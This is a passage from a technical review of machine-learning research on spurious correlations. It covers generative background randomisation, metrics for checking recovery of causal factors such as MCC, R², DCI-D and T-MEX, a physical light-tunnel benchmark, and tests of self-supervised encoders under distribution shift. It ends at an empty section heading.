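When the dataset has no suitable partners, an image generator can make them. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) assumes that the object in a photograph determines the label and that the background is spurious. A detector locates the object from its class name, and a segmentation model outlines it. A diffusion model then replaces the background, following prompts such as "lake" or "forest". Each training photograph yields four variants.

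Two variants of the same photograph form a positive pair, so each pair shows the same bird against two unrelated backgrounds. This imitates an intervention on the background more closely than cropping does, because it removes the original background. After the contrastive stage, the researchers fine-tune the network with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest current loss. This step requires class and background labels for all the training images.

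| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generative randomisation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

Generative randomisation improves on plain training by 12 to 22 points. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network on balanced data, gets almost the same results on Waterbirds and NICO++, and it needs group labels only for the validation set. Generative randomisation is clearly better only on MetaShift.

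An ablation separates the effect of the generated images from that of the contrastive loss. Without the contrastive stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, below the 91.6% for GroupDRO on the original photographs. The generated images did not help by themselves, but using them as positive pairs added 2.9 points.

The method depends on cutting the object out cleanly, which is easier for a bird than for a chest tube lying across a lung. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the quality and diversity of the generated images.

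### Compared with well-tuned ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a common set of datasets and tuning procedures, and found that well-tuned ordinary training matched methods designed to generalise to new domains.

The effect on MatchDG can be seen on PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, where its gain over ordinary training shrank from 1.5 points with a ResNet-18 to 0.4 points with the larger ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50, Mahajan and colleagues quote DomainBed's result for ordinary training, 85.7%, against 86.1% for MatchDG. Invariant risk minimization scored 84.4%, and even random same-class matches gave 85.5%. The hybrid version of MatchDG made a more substantial gain, reaching 87.5%, although the figures come from two different research groups. Behnam and Wang's more recent result on PACS is also in line with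 DomainBed, since their advantage disappeared once they fine-tuned the whole network.

Results differ on datasets with a strong, known spurious feature, such as Waterbirds. Plain training there trails the best methods by more than 20 points in worst-group accuracy, and nothing in the 2026 comparisons suggests that ordinary tuning closes this gap. PACS tests whether a model can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, whereas Waterbirds tests the combinations of bird and background that contradict the training correlation.

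The 2026 comparisons also suggest that plain training is too weak a baseline for these datasets, because the specialised methods receive information about the groups, and simple methods that use similar information come close to them. If retraining the last layer is enough, as the success of deep feature reweighting suggests, the ordinary network must already have represented the bird, but its classifier used that representation badly. Re-pairing should matter most when the easy feature has prevented the encoder from learning the useful one at all, as with the small digit.

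Scores from different papers are hard to combine. Deep feature reweighting scored 92.3% on Waterbirds in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues but 82.2% in the one by Nadir and colleagues, who gave the method estimated background labels. That ten-point difference is larger than most gaps between the specialised methods on this dataset.

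## Checking whether the true factors were recovered

Researchers can't tell from high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds whether an encoder has separated the bird from its background. They need images whose factors they already know, and a score that compares those factors with the learned coordinates. All the common scores can be high even when the encoder hasn't recovered the factors, and some can be low when it has.

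### What MCC, R² and DCI measure

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA published between 2020 and 2025. Twenty-five relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on a score called DCI.

MCC averages the correlations between the factors $z_j$ and their matched coordinates, using the best matching $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\mathrm{Corr}(z_j,\hat z_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

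For $R^2$, a regression uses all the coordinates together, so no matching is needed.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and most researchers who use it report the disentanglement part, DCI-D. They train a model to predict every factor from the coordinates and record how important coordinate $i$ was for predicting factor $j$. Dividing by the coordinate's total importance gives shares $p_{ij}$ that add up to one. The score for coordinate $i$ is

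$$D_i = 1+\frac{\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}}{\log d}$$

A coordinate scores 1 if it helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. DCI-D is the average of these scores, weighted by each coordinate's total importance.

| Score | What a perfect score is meant to show |
|---|---|
| MCC with ordinary correlation | Recovery up to permutation and rescaling |
| MCC with rank correlation | Elementwise nonlinear recovery |
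| $R^2$ from a linear regression | Recovery up to a linear map |
| $R^2$ from a nonlinear regression | The coordinates contain the factor in some form |
| DCI-D | No coordinate mixes factors, though several may share one |

Checking block identification requires two nonlinear regressions. The learned block should predict its own true factors almost perfectly, and it should predict the other factors no better than those true factors do.

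### One encoder, two MCC scores

Suppose an encoder mixes the animal $z_1$ and the ground $z_2$, both with variance 1, into the coordinates

$$\hat z_1 = z_1+0.5z_2,\qquad \hat z_2=0.5z_1+z_2$$

If the two factors have correlation $\rho$, each factor's correlation with its matched coordinate is

$$\frac{1+0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}$$

For independent factors this is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.894. For a correlation of 0.9 it is $1.45/\sqrt{2.15}$, or 0.989.

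| Correlation of animal and ground | MCC | Linear $R^2$ | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 1 | 0.08 |

The encoder is the same in both rows. With independent factors, an MCC of 0.989 would mean that each coordinate contained only 0.15 units of the wrong factor per unit of the right one. Here each coordinate contains 0.5 units. An engineer who trusted the higher score might delete the second coordinate to remove information about the ground, but much of it would remain in the first.

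$R^2$ is perfect because the mixture is reversible. For example, the animal equals $(4\hat z_1-2\hat z_2)/3$. The DCI-D column uses the sizes of these regression weights as importances. Two thirds of each coordinate's importance goes to one factor and one third to the other, which is enough to bring the score close to zero. A low DCI-D can therefore occur both for this encoder, from which a linear head could recover every factor, and for one that has mixed the factors irreversibly.

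### How the scores fail

Joshi and colleagues studied such failures systematically. They constructed the coordinates directly from known factors instead of training an encoder, so any misleading score came from the metric.

The MCC of a linearly mixed encoder provably approaches 1 as the factors become more strongly correlated. In experiments, it reached 0.97 for an encoder that mixed every factor, and the problem grew worse with more factors. This matters particularly for causal representation learning because causally related factors are usually correlated.

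Scores can also stay high when factors are lost. When an encoder outputs fewer coordinates than there are factors, MCC averages only over the matched pairs, so it stayed at 1.0 even when only one of ten factors was left. The average $R^2$ over all ten factors correctly fell to about 0.1. Joshi and colleagues report a perfect DCI-D score with nine of ten factors lost, and they prove that this happens with unlimited data. No coordinate helps to predict a lost factor, so that factor has no weight in the DCI-D average. Yet in their results for 1,000 samples, DCI-D declines steadily as factors disappear, probably because a model fitted to a finite sample gives the lost factors some importance by accident. DCI-D is therefore not a dependable check for missing factors.

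An encoder loses no information by dropping a factor that the remaining factors determine, as in the electrical circuit example. $R^2$ and DCI-D can account for this when the dropped factor is a function of one other factor, such as its cube. They failed to do so when it depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, so they gave lower scores to encoders that had lost no information.

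Extra coordinates make some scores too low and others too high. An encoder might, for example, represent an angle by its sine and cosine, both of which are needed to determine the angle. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of coordinates per factor from two to ten, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, even though every factor remained recoverable. For linearly mixed encoders, DCI-D misleadingly rose from 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten.

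Random numbers can score well on MCC when there are many coordinates and few samples, because some coordinate will correlate with each factor by chance and MCC selects the best matches. Joshi and colleagues generated coordinates without reference to the factors. With half as many coordinates as samples, these random codes had an MCC of 0.83. DCI-D also rose, though less, while $R^2$ on held-out data stayed near zero.

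They recommend distrusting MCC when the number of coordinates $m$ exceeds a tenth of the number of samples $n$. But their own approximation for the score of a random code is $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$, which depends much more on the number of samples than on this ratio:

| Coordinates | Samples | Ratio | Approximate MCC of a random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
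| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The formula also underestimates the score in small samples, giving 0.48 where the observed score was 0.83. Scoring a random code of the same size on the same samples is safer than either the rule or the formula.

Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated factors. It is a sound way to check whether the whole representation contains every factor up to a linear map, but it doesn't show whether a single coordinate captures only one factor.

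### Treating coordinates as measurements

In the pasture example, a coordinate that records only soil moisture will predict grass height with an $R^2$ of 0.5, because moisture affects height. If height had much less noise of its own, $R^2$ would be close to 1, even though the coordinate still recorded only moisture.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of $R^2$ and proposes treating learned coordinates as measurements of hidden variables. A thermometer reading depends on temperature and may be correlated with ice cream sales, but once you know the temperature, knowing the sales doesn't help you predict the reading. Similarly, a clean moisture coordinate should not vary with grass height when moisture is fixed.

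Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), checks this with statistical tests. The researcher first writes down which factors each coordinate, or block of coordinates, should depend on. An identifiability theorem may supply this list, or the task may. For every block $\hat z_{A_j}$ and factor $z_i$, a test then checks whether

$$\hat z_{A_j}\perp z_i \mid \text{all the other true factors}$$

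T-MEX is the number of cases in which the test result disagrees with the list, so lower is better. Even a correct encoder can score above zero, because the tests make some errors. Suppose one coordinate should depend only on the first of three factors, and the tests use a 5% significance level. Even if the tests detect every real dependence, they will report each of the two absent ones up to 5% of the time, which gives a correct encoder an expected score of up to 0.1.

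Yao, Huang and colleagues tried this in a simulation with three hidden factors. They compared a well-trained encoder, an undertrained one, and a copy of the well-trained one with the second and third factors mixed into its output. Each encoder's coordinate was supposed to measure only the first factor. They averaged the scores over 50 datasets.

| Encoder | T-MEX | $R^2$, factor 1 | $R^2$, factor 2 | $R^2$, factor 3 |
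|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The deliberately mixed encoder looks quite selective when judged by $R^2$ alone. It predicts the first factor well, and the gap in $R^2$ between that factor and the others is wider than for the well-trained encoder. However, T-MEX detected both leaks in every dataset.

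The researchers also used the simulation to test whether the coordinate was useful for causal inference. The first factor was a hidden common cause of two observed variables, and the researchers used the learned coordinate in place of that factor to estimate the effect of one variable on the other. The estimates had larger errors when T-MEX was higher.

Elementwise recovery, where each learned coordinate is a stretched or bent version of one true variable, supports some causal calculations but not others. Such a coordinate can be good enough for adjusting for a common cause. If it stands for the treatment or the outcome, the scale matters, because an effect "per degree" has no meaning when the coordinate isn't in degrees.

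The real-world test used videos of ants in groups of three, some of them exposed to a pathogen at random. The task was to estimate how exposure affected grooming. Among 2,400 models, Yao, Huang and colleagues kept those that classified grooming with over 80% accuracy. Of these, models with a T-MEX of 1 had larger errors in the estimated effect than models with a T-MEX of 0, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0047). T-MEX therefore helped identify which of the accurate classifiers gave better estimates, although the p-value doesn't measure how much better they were.

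T-MEX requires the true values of the factors, since each test holds the other factors fixed. It counts leaks without measuring their size, so with a large sample it may count a leak too small to matter. It may also miss a serious leak if the test is weak. When Joshi and colleagues included T-MEX in their wider comparison, correlation between factors didn't affect its result for a perfect encoder, but T-MEX returned no value for small samples.

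### A light tunnel with five known inputs

Most tests of recovery use simulated data, often generated to match the method's own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device, a small tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, sit between them on rotating frames. Other sensors measure light intensity, the current the lamp draws and the polarisers' angles.

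The true factors are the five inputs that the experimenters control: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the two polariser angles. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of each colour until the camera saturates, and the polarisers scale the light by a factor of $\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)$. Polarisers set 60 degrees apart pass about a quarter of the light they pass when aligned.

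Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the method of Buchholz and colleagues requires. They took 10,000 photographs without intervention and another 10,000 for each input under an intervention on it, 60,000 in all. To confirm that the photographs contained the factors, they trained a small network on 5,000 labelled examples. It predicted the inputs of new photographs with an $R^2$ of 0.976.

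A simulated copy of the tunnel served as a control. Its images came from a small neural network, trained on 108,900 other photographs, that generated noise-free images from the same inputs. Its sensor readings came from physical formulas.

#### The contrastive method

In the corrected version of their paper, Gamella and colleagues report these averages over five training runs for the method of Buchholz and colleagues, which learns to distinguish intervened photographs from ordinary ones:

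| Images | MCC | Graph errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

With five factors, an encoder that recovered one perfectly and filled the other coordinates with noise would score about 0.2, so 0.285 is very poor. The estimated graphs also differed greatly between runs. On the simulated images, the method made exactly two graph errors in every run, which could come from a single reversed arrow. Gamella and colleagues gave the method some help by following the original paper in keeping as many arrows as the true graph contains, a number nobody would know in practice.

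Poor tuning doesn't explain the failure. In a search over 54 combinations of training settings, the average recovery score never exceeded 0.36, and the average number of graph errors never fell below six. Gamella and colleagues also used a slightly deeper image encoder than the original, because they found it helped.

They attribute the failure to noise. The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. Turning the polarisers changes the strength of the flicker relative to the camera noise, so the noise isn't a constant amount added to every image. They suggest that noise may hide the small differences between intervened and ordinary data that the method has to detect.

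This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The simulated images lack some fine detail, such as reflections from the polariser frames, and they are generated by a neural network, the kind of mixing function on which Buchholz and colleagues originally tested their method. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a more direct test.

The researchers describe each intervention on the inputs as adding a constant to its target. If the target still depended on its causes in the same way, this resembles the mower that removes five centimetres from every field, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the method will recover the graph or the separate factors. That might explain why the method scored below 1 even on simulated images, but it can't explain the drop from 0.891 to 0.285, since both sets of images came from the same inputs.

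#### The multi-view method

Gamella and colleagues also tested the multi-view method that Yao, Xu and colleagues published in 2023, which keeps only the factors that two views share. The photograph depends on all five inputs. A second view combines the lamp's current with the readings of the first two light sensors, which depend only on the three colours. Two further views contain one angle sensor's reading each. Pairing the photograph with the second view should therefore recover the colours, and pairing it with an angle sensor's reading should recover that angle. As in the original experiments, the researchers specified which coordinates the views shared.

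The table shows the $R^2$ of a nonlinear regression on real data, for a typical combination of settings in their search. Each figure is an average over the encoders for the two views.

| Photograph paired with | Red | Green | Blue | First angle | Second angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and current sensors | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| First angle sensor | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
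| Second angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The method recovered the colours fairly well but not the angles. The same image encoder predicted the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993 when the researchers trained it with labels, so the photographs did contain the information needed to recover them.

Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angles affect the photographs too subtly for this kind of training to detect, whereas a camera records red, green and blue in separate channels. The physics supports this, because the overall dimming depends only on the difference between the two angles. An encoder therefore has to find each angle from weaker clues, perhaps the reflections from the frames.

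An average as low as 0.38 also suggests that the angle sensor's encoder lost information about the angle. The sensor's reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle, and the encoder has no other input. If the encoder had simply passed on this reading, it would have scored close to 1, and the average of the two encoders' scores would have been about 0.5 even if the image encoder were useless. Training rewards agreement between the two encoders, so an image encoder that fails to find the angle may also make the sensor's encoder worse.

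The 0.64 for the second angle in the first row is harder to interpret, because the causal model makes some inputs dependent and the true colours may also predict the angle. Yao, Huang and colleagues cite the light tunnel study when they warn that $R^2$ is easy to misread under causal dependence. Yao also led the work on the multi-view method, so the warning is a partial reply to the study. It applies to the figures for factors that the method should have discarded, but not to the method's failure to recover the angles.

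Performance on the simulated copy was not much better, so noise is not the main obstacle for this method.

#### A third method, and the limits of the test

The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the experimenters intervene at random times, and from a record of which input they changed. It failed on both versions of the tunnel. The $R^2$ between each factor and its assigned coordinates averaged 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues found no definite explanation, but they suggest that a failure in one of the method's many parts could affect all the others.

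They tried to rule out their own mistakes by using the original code where possible, consulting the methods' inventors and first repeating some of the original synthetic experiments. Small decisions about preprocessing and network design still drastically affected some of the methods. The contrastive method, for example, failed whenever the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean.

The study covers one method from each of three families, chosen partly because public code was available. The experimenters invented the causal relations between the inputs, so the tunnel can test assumptions about how factors turn into images, but not whether real causes follow a linear model. Gamella and colleagues expect a method that fails on such a simple system to fail on more complex ones, but success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere.

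Three later studies used the tunnel but did not measure recovery of the factors, so they provide no evidence against the 2025 result. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the benchmark data to predict how changing the red light affects a sensor behind the polarisers, whose angles are hidden from the model. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) measures accuracy on sensor data from a new environment. Kostin and colleagues fit linear models to frozen CLIP representations of tunnel images to study adaptation to a new domain.

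### A procedure for checking recovery

An engineer can combine the lessons of these studies to check whether an encoder has recovered the true factors. For the cow detector, the check might go as follows.

1. **Make a test set with known factors.** One could photograph a model cow and a model horse on interchangeable backgrounds under an adjustable lamp. Since the engineer controls the factors, they can vary independently in the test set, even if cows and grass go together in the training data. In the worked example, this would lower the misleading MCC of 0.989 to 0.894. Some combinations may be unlike anything in the training data, so it is worth scoring the familiar ones separately as well.

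2. **Find the highest and lowest scores to expect.** Training the same network with labels shows how much of each factor the images reveal. A random code with the same number of coordinates, scored on the same images, shows what MCC or DCI-D would be by chance. An untrained encoder is a stricter control, because even raw observations can score well, as they did in the simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues.

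3. **Choose the scores to suit the planned use, and report each factor separately.** A single average could have hidden the fact that the multi-view method found the colours and missed the angles.

| Planned use | Main score | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear head on everything | Linear $R^2$ for each factor | Compare with the labelled network |
| Delete the coordinate for the ground | MCC on independently varied factors | Try to predict the ground from the remaining coordinates |
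| Keep a block for the animal | Nonlinear $R^2$ for the animal's factors | T-MEX for the ground and the light |
| Read off a causal graph | Graph errors | MCC or T-MEX for the coordinates |

The last row needs both scores because a correct graph doesn't guarantee correct coordinates. Yao, Huang and colleagues show that a standard causal discovery algorithm can find the correct graph from mixed coordinates.

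4. **Repeat the test with a real camera.** Simulated scenes are useful for finding faults cheaply, and they can be elaborate. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, provide about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames with known factors, including robots and traffic. But a method can do well on clean simulated images and fail on real ones. The engineer should also photograph the same scene many times without changing anything. If a coordinate varies as much between these photographs as it does when the lamp changes, it isn't a usable measurement of the light.

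## Testing accuracy under shift against a fair baseline

Even if a representation encodes an animal's shape, a classifier may not use it when the animal is on a beach. Only a test on shifted data can show whether it does. A claim that contrastive learning helps also needs a comparison between two systems that differ only in their training loss. Many published comparisons don't meet this standard because one system has a larger network, more data, or a classifier that has already seen labels from the new distribution.

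### One encoder, two heads

*How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) predates today's large encoders but is still useful because it separates two causes of failure that most tests combine. The researchers compared eight training methods on six datasets. Three methods were self-supervised (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam), four were autoencoders, including a VAE, and one was ordinary supervised training. BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives.

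They expected the methods trained without labels to do better under shift. A supervised network can stop learning once one feature predicts the label, whereas training a network to describe the image itself rewards it for learning the other features too.

For each frozen encoder $f$, they trained two linear heads. The ordinary head, $c_i$, learned from the training distribution. The retrained head, $c_o$, learned from a small labelled sample of the shifted distribution. Writing $\mathrm{acc}_i$ for accuracy on the training distribution and $\mathrm{acc}_o$ for accuracy on the shifted one, they defined

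$$\text{linear head bias: } b=\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i)$$

$$\text{shift sensitivity: } s=\mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)$$

Head bias and shift sensitivity add up to the ordinary drop in accuracy. Suppose a cow detector scores 95% on farms and 60% on beaches, and retraining its head on some beach photographs raises its beach accuracy to 85%. Of the 35 points lost, 25 are head bias and 10 are shift sensitivity. The encoder encoded most of the necessary information, but the ordinary head did not use it well.

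### Digits beside objects

The clearest result comes from MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image shows a handwritten digit next to a photograph. In training, every 0 appears with a car and every 1 with a plane, so either half reveals the label. The shifted data pair digits and objects at random, and the task is to name the object, which guessing gets right 50% of the time.

| Naming the object | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
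|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, ordinary head | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Shifted data, ordinary head | 51.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Shifted data, retrained head | 86.1% | 79.9% | 51.5% |
| Linear head bias, in points | 34.8 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Shift sensitivity, in points | 13.7 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The second row equals the third minus the head bias. Under the usual protocol, all three kinds of encoder fail equally, with about 51% accuracy, but retraining the heads shows that they fail for different reasons. The self-supervised encoders had kept information about the object that the ordinary head did not use. The supervised encoder had kept almost no information about the object that a linear head could use. Self-supervised training therefore produced a better encoder, but the finished classifier was no more robust.

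The ordinary head ignored the object even though the digit was no better a predictor in training. In the earlier example, the background was the better predictor. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of preference. When a linear head can separate the classes perfectly and has little regularisation, it tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, which favours features that vary a lot because they need only small weights. Suppose the digit contributes +5 or −5 to the representation and the object +1 or −1. The smallest weights that separate the classes with a margin of 1 are 5/26 for the digit and 1/26 for the object. The digit then supplies 25/26 of the score, or 96%, and decides the answer whenever the two disagree.

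Their remedy is whitening. Before fitting the head, they transform the representation so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This needs no labels from the new distribution. In their theoretical model, a reliable feature predicts the label almost perfectly, and a spurious feature, five times as large, agrees with the label 90% of the time. At the noise level used in their simulation, their formula implies that the reliable feature contributes about 46 times as much as the spurious one to the whitened classifier's score.

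But as the agreement approaches 100%, the two contributions become equal, so whitening would probably not help the MNIST-CIFAR classifier. It also can't help when the spurious feature is the better predictor in the training data.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with coloured shapes. When colour revealed the shape perfectly in training, self-supervised encoders with retrained heads identified 82.7% of shapes, compared with 52.5% for autoencoders and 44.0% for the supervised encoder. With ordinary heads, all three scored 33%, which is chance. But when the researchers weakened the correlation between colour and shape to 0.75 or less, the supervised and self-supervised encoders both identified every shape with retrained heads. The advantage of the self-supervised encoders thus depended on a training set with almost no exceptions to the spurious rule, whereas a real collection of farm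 photographs would usually include some, such as a few cows on sand.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that contrastive encoders suppress the harder of two features. Shi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Robinson and colleagues to the choice of head. The head can't be the whole explanation, because a head trained to read the small digit still failed in the experiment with one large and one small digit. Another possible reason is that MNIST-CIFAR contains only two kinds of digit. In a batch of 128 images, many share the same digit, so an encoder can't find an image's partner from the kind of digit alone.

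### Hospitals and continents

Two of the other datasets contain real shifts. Camelyon17 involves detecting breast cancer in tissue scans from a new hospital. FMoW involves classifying buildings and land use in satellite images, and its score is the accuracy in the worst region. The figures for the ordinary heads again come from subtracting the head bias.

| Dataset | Head | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
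|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Ordinary | 81.0% | 55.2% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Retrained | 89.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| FMoW | Ordinary | 22.3% | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| FMoW | Retrained | 29.6% | 22.8% | 35.6% |

On Camelyon17, the self-supervised encoders scored 1.6 points higher than the supervised one with ordinary heads and 3.0 points higher with retrained heads. These differences are small, since results typically varied by one to three points between runs. On FMoW, the supervised encoder scored about six points higher with either type of head.

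Shi and colleagues emphasise shift sensitivity, the drop in accuracy under shift, and interpret a smaller drop as a sign of stability. On FMoW, the drop was 9.1 points for the self-supervised encoders and 37.7 for the supervised one. But the self-supervised encoders lost less mainly because their accuracy was lower to begin with. Adding the drop back to the accuracy under shift gives the accuracy on the training distribution, which was 38.7% for the self-supervised encoders and 73.3% for the supervised one. Choosing the less sensitive system here would give lower accuracy both before and after the shift.

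The researchers also made harder versions of both datasets by choosing training images so that the hospital or region predicted the label. In the extreme version of Camelyon17, two hospitals supplied only benign tissue and a third only malignant tissue. With retrained heads, accuracy was 80.9% for self-supervised encoders, 83.1% for autoencoders and 73.4% for the supervised encoder. On the extreme version of FMoW, the self-supervised encoders moved slightly ahead of the supervised one, with 26.9% accuracy against 25.7%.

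With ordinary heads, self-supervised encoders reached 76.8% accuracy on the extreme version of Camelyon17, compared with 67.5% for the supervised encoder. This is the study's best evidence that self-supervised training can make a finished classifier more robust without labels from the new distribution, but it is weak because the supervised results had a standard deviation of six points or more. At half the correlation, the two kinds of encoder were nearly equal (77.8% and 78.1%), and on the extreme version of FMoW the supervised encoder was slightly ahead.

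### How much the contrastive loss contributed

Training without labels apparently caused most of the improvement on MNIST-CIFAR, since autoencoders achieved most of it without contrastive learning. With retrained heads, the autoencoders beat the supervised encoder by 28 points, and the self-supervised encoders beat it by about 35. The kind of loss mattered more for the coloured shapes, where autoencoders gained less than nine points and self-supervised encoders nearly 39.

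Negatives made little difference on MNIST-CIFAR either. SimCLR, the only one of the three self-supervised methods that uses them, scored 85.8%, between BYOL's 84.8% and SimSiam's 87.8%. SimCLR was the best of the three on Camelyon17, with 92.7%, but BYOL was the best on the coloured shapes. The study is therefore stronger evidence about learning from related views than about InfoNCE.

The MNIST-CIFAR networks also differed in width, because Shi and colleagues tuned each one's width separately. They chose a base width of 16 channels for supervised training, 32 for SimCLR, 64 for BYOL and 128 for SimSiam. Width could explain part of the six-point gap between self-supervised encoders and autoencoders, but it doesn't explain the supervised failure, because the plain autoencoder also had 16 channels and scored 81.1%.

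The most favourable results also require labels from the new distribution. For the two real datasets, Shi and colleagues retrained the heads on 10% of the original shifted test set and used a separate labelled validation set from outside the training distribution for tuning. An engineer with those labels could also fine-tune the whole supervised network, but Shi and colleagues retrained only its head and didn't test this.

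### Larger encoders and changing rankings

Recent encoders are far larger, but comparisons between them rarely isolate the effect of the loss. *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates frozen encoders with linear heads trained on ImageNet, which corresponds to the ordinary head of Shi and colleagues. The paper's self-supervised model, also called DINOv3, was the most robust to image corruptions. On two harder test sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the best models trained on images with text beat the best supervised one. The models differ in size and training data, and some were trained on huge web datasets, so their scores can't show what the loss contributed.

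A smaller comparison, *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), trained models on one collection of disaster images and tested them on another. SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and DINO transferred best. The study calls all four contrastive, but BYOL and DINO don't use negative examples, so the result again favours learning from related views in general rather than contrastive learning specifically.

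Average accuracy can also hide a large weakness in contrastively pretrained models. In Qiang and colleagues' supplementary test of spurious correlations, SimCLR had a test accuracy of 76.2% overall but only 19.2% on the worst group. Their rebalanced batches raised worst-group accuracy to only 24.9%. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis and Picard, 2026) addresses the considerable loss of accuracy that such models can have in a new domain. It adjusts the InfoNCE temperature according to how likely a negative is to come from the same domain as the original image. This improved accuracy under shift on a variant of a handwritten-digit dataset, but the method requires domain labels.

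Accuracy on familiar data poorly predicts which encoder will do best after a shift. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares 15 frozen encoders on images of blood cells from different laboratories. The best encoder on the original data, DinoBloom-L, fell to tenth place on the most strongly shifted dataset, even though its pretraining data included the target domains. In eight of 12 combinations of training and test data, the encoder that ranked first on the original data did not rank first after the shift. How well the original ranking held also depended on whether the classifier was linear or nearest-neighbour.

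The choice of layer can change the result too. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that intermediate layers of pretrained vision transformers are significantly more robust than the final layer when the new images differ from the pretraining data. A comparison that uses only the final layer could therefore underrate an encoder whose earlier layers still contain the useful feature. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends such tests to DINOv3 encoders with up to seven billion parameters.

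### A bound on the cost of a shift

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, try to prove that a contrastive loss limits the damage from a shift. They assume that each positive pair consists of two images from the same hidden class. Their classifier compares an image's representation with the average representation of each class, and the shift moves each average by at most a distance $\epsilon$.

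Let $R$ be the maximum length of a representation and $L$ the maximum slope of the loss function. Moving two class averages changes the difference between their scores by at most $2R\epsilon$, and so changes the loss by at most $2LR\epsilon$. This gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}\le\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{un}}-\tau_c}{1-\tau_c}+2LR\epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{un}}$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$ is the classifier's average loss on two-class tasks, and $\tau_c$ is the probability that a negative belongs to the same class as the original image. The formula leaves out a term for the finite size of the training set. If $R=L=1$ and the averages move by 0.1, the shift adds at most 0.2 to the bound.

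Alvandi and Rezaei's printed theorem subtracts the shift term instead of adding it. That would make the guarantee better as the shift grows, although they call the term a penalty. The plus sign above follows from their argument about the slope of the loss.

Even with the right sign, the bound doesn't cover the full shift of a move to a new hospital, because $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$ takes only the class averages from the new distribution. The images to be classified still come from the pretraining distribution. The shift term would also be the same for a supervised encoder with the same $R$ and $\epsilon$, so the bound gives no reason to expect contrastive encoders to be more robust than others.

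Their experiments test the simpler idea that accuracy falls as the class averages move further. On CIFAR10 images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the measured distance grew. On PACS, the measured shift rose from 3.4 for photographs to 7.7 for sketches, and the unsupervised encoder's two-class accuracy fell from 81.5% to 66.4%. The pattern did not hold on the full seven-class task, where cartoons had a larger shift (5.5) than photographs but also higher accuracy, 50.0% against 31.3%. A large distance can therefore be a sign of lower accuracy, but not a reliable one.

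### A live test at Spotify

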